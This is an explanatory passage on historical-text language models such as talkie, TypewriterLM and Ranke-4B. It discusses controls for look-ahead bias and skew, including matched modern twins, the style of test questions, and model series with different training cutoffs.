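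Six of seven modern models did significantly better than the yearly series, so they probably remembered which years had strong growth. This memory didn't produce a detectable gain when the researchers used the models to estimate current growth from central-bank documents. The gains from look-ahead were a few percent, but with only 50 quarters, the smallest gain the test could reliably detect was 8.8 to 13.1%. The experiment therefore doesn't establish how much look-ahead distorts this kind of forecast.

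A second kind of control is a matched modern model. According to talkie-lm's *talkie 13b*, talkie's developers trained a twin on FineWeb with the same architecture and amount of computation, and offer both models for download. The two did similarly on basic language and number tasks. The twin did better on knowledge tests, but removing questions that would make no sense in 1930 roughly halved the difference. Some of the remaining difference may come from scanning errors and the subjects old books cover, so comparing the two models doesn't isolate the effect of dates.

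The style of a test can also bias such comparisons. When Luo and colleagues rewrote a test of everyday common sense in the manner of the 1800s, TypewriterLM's accuracy rose from 36.2% to 40.0%, while the modern model Qwen3-4B's fell from 66.2% to 54.0%.

A series of models with different cutoffs would be the most useful control for studying skew. Ranke-4B's 1929 and 1946 versions both cover the 1920s, but only the 1946 version was trained on text written about that decade afterward. Researchers could ask both to date events from the 1920s and to estimate how often banks failed in those years. If the two corpora were otherwise alike, any difference in the answers would come from the later writing. Researchers can't isolate this effect with a modern model, because it learned from text written in the 1920s and later text about the decade together.

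Such an experiment needs models that recall enough for their errors to be worth measuring. The best version of TypewriterLM could explain and correctly date only 6.2% of events before its cutoff, compared with about a third for talkie. Larger corpora should help, and talkie's developers estimate that they can collect well over a trillion tokens of historical text, about four times what they have used so far.
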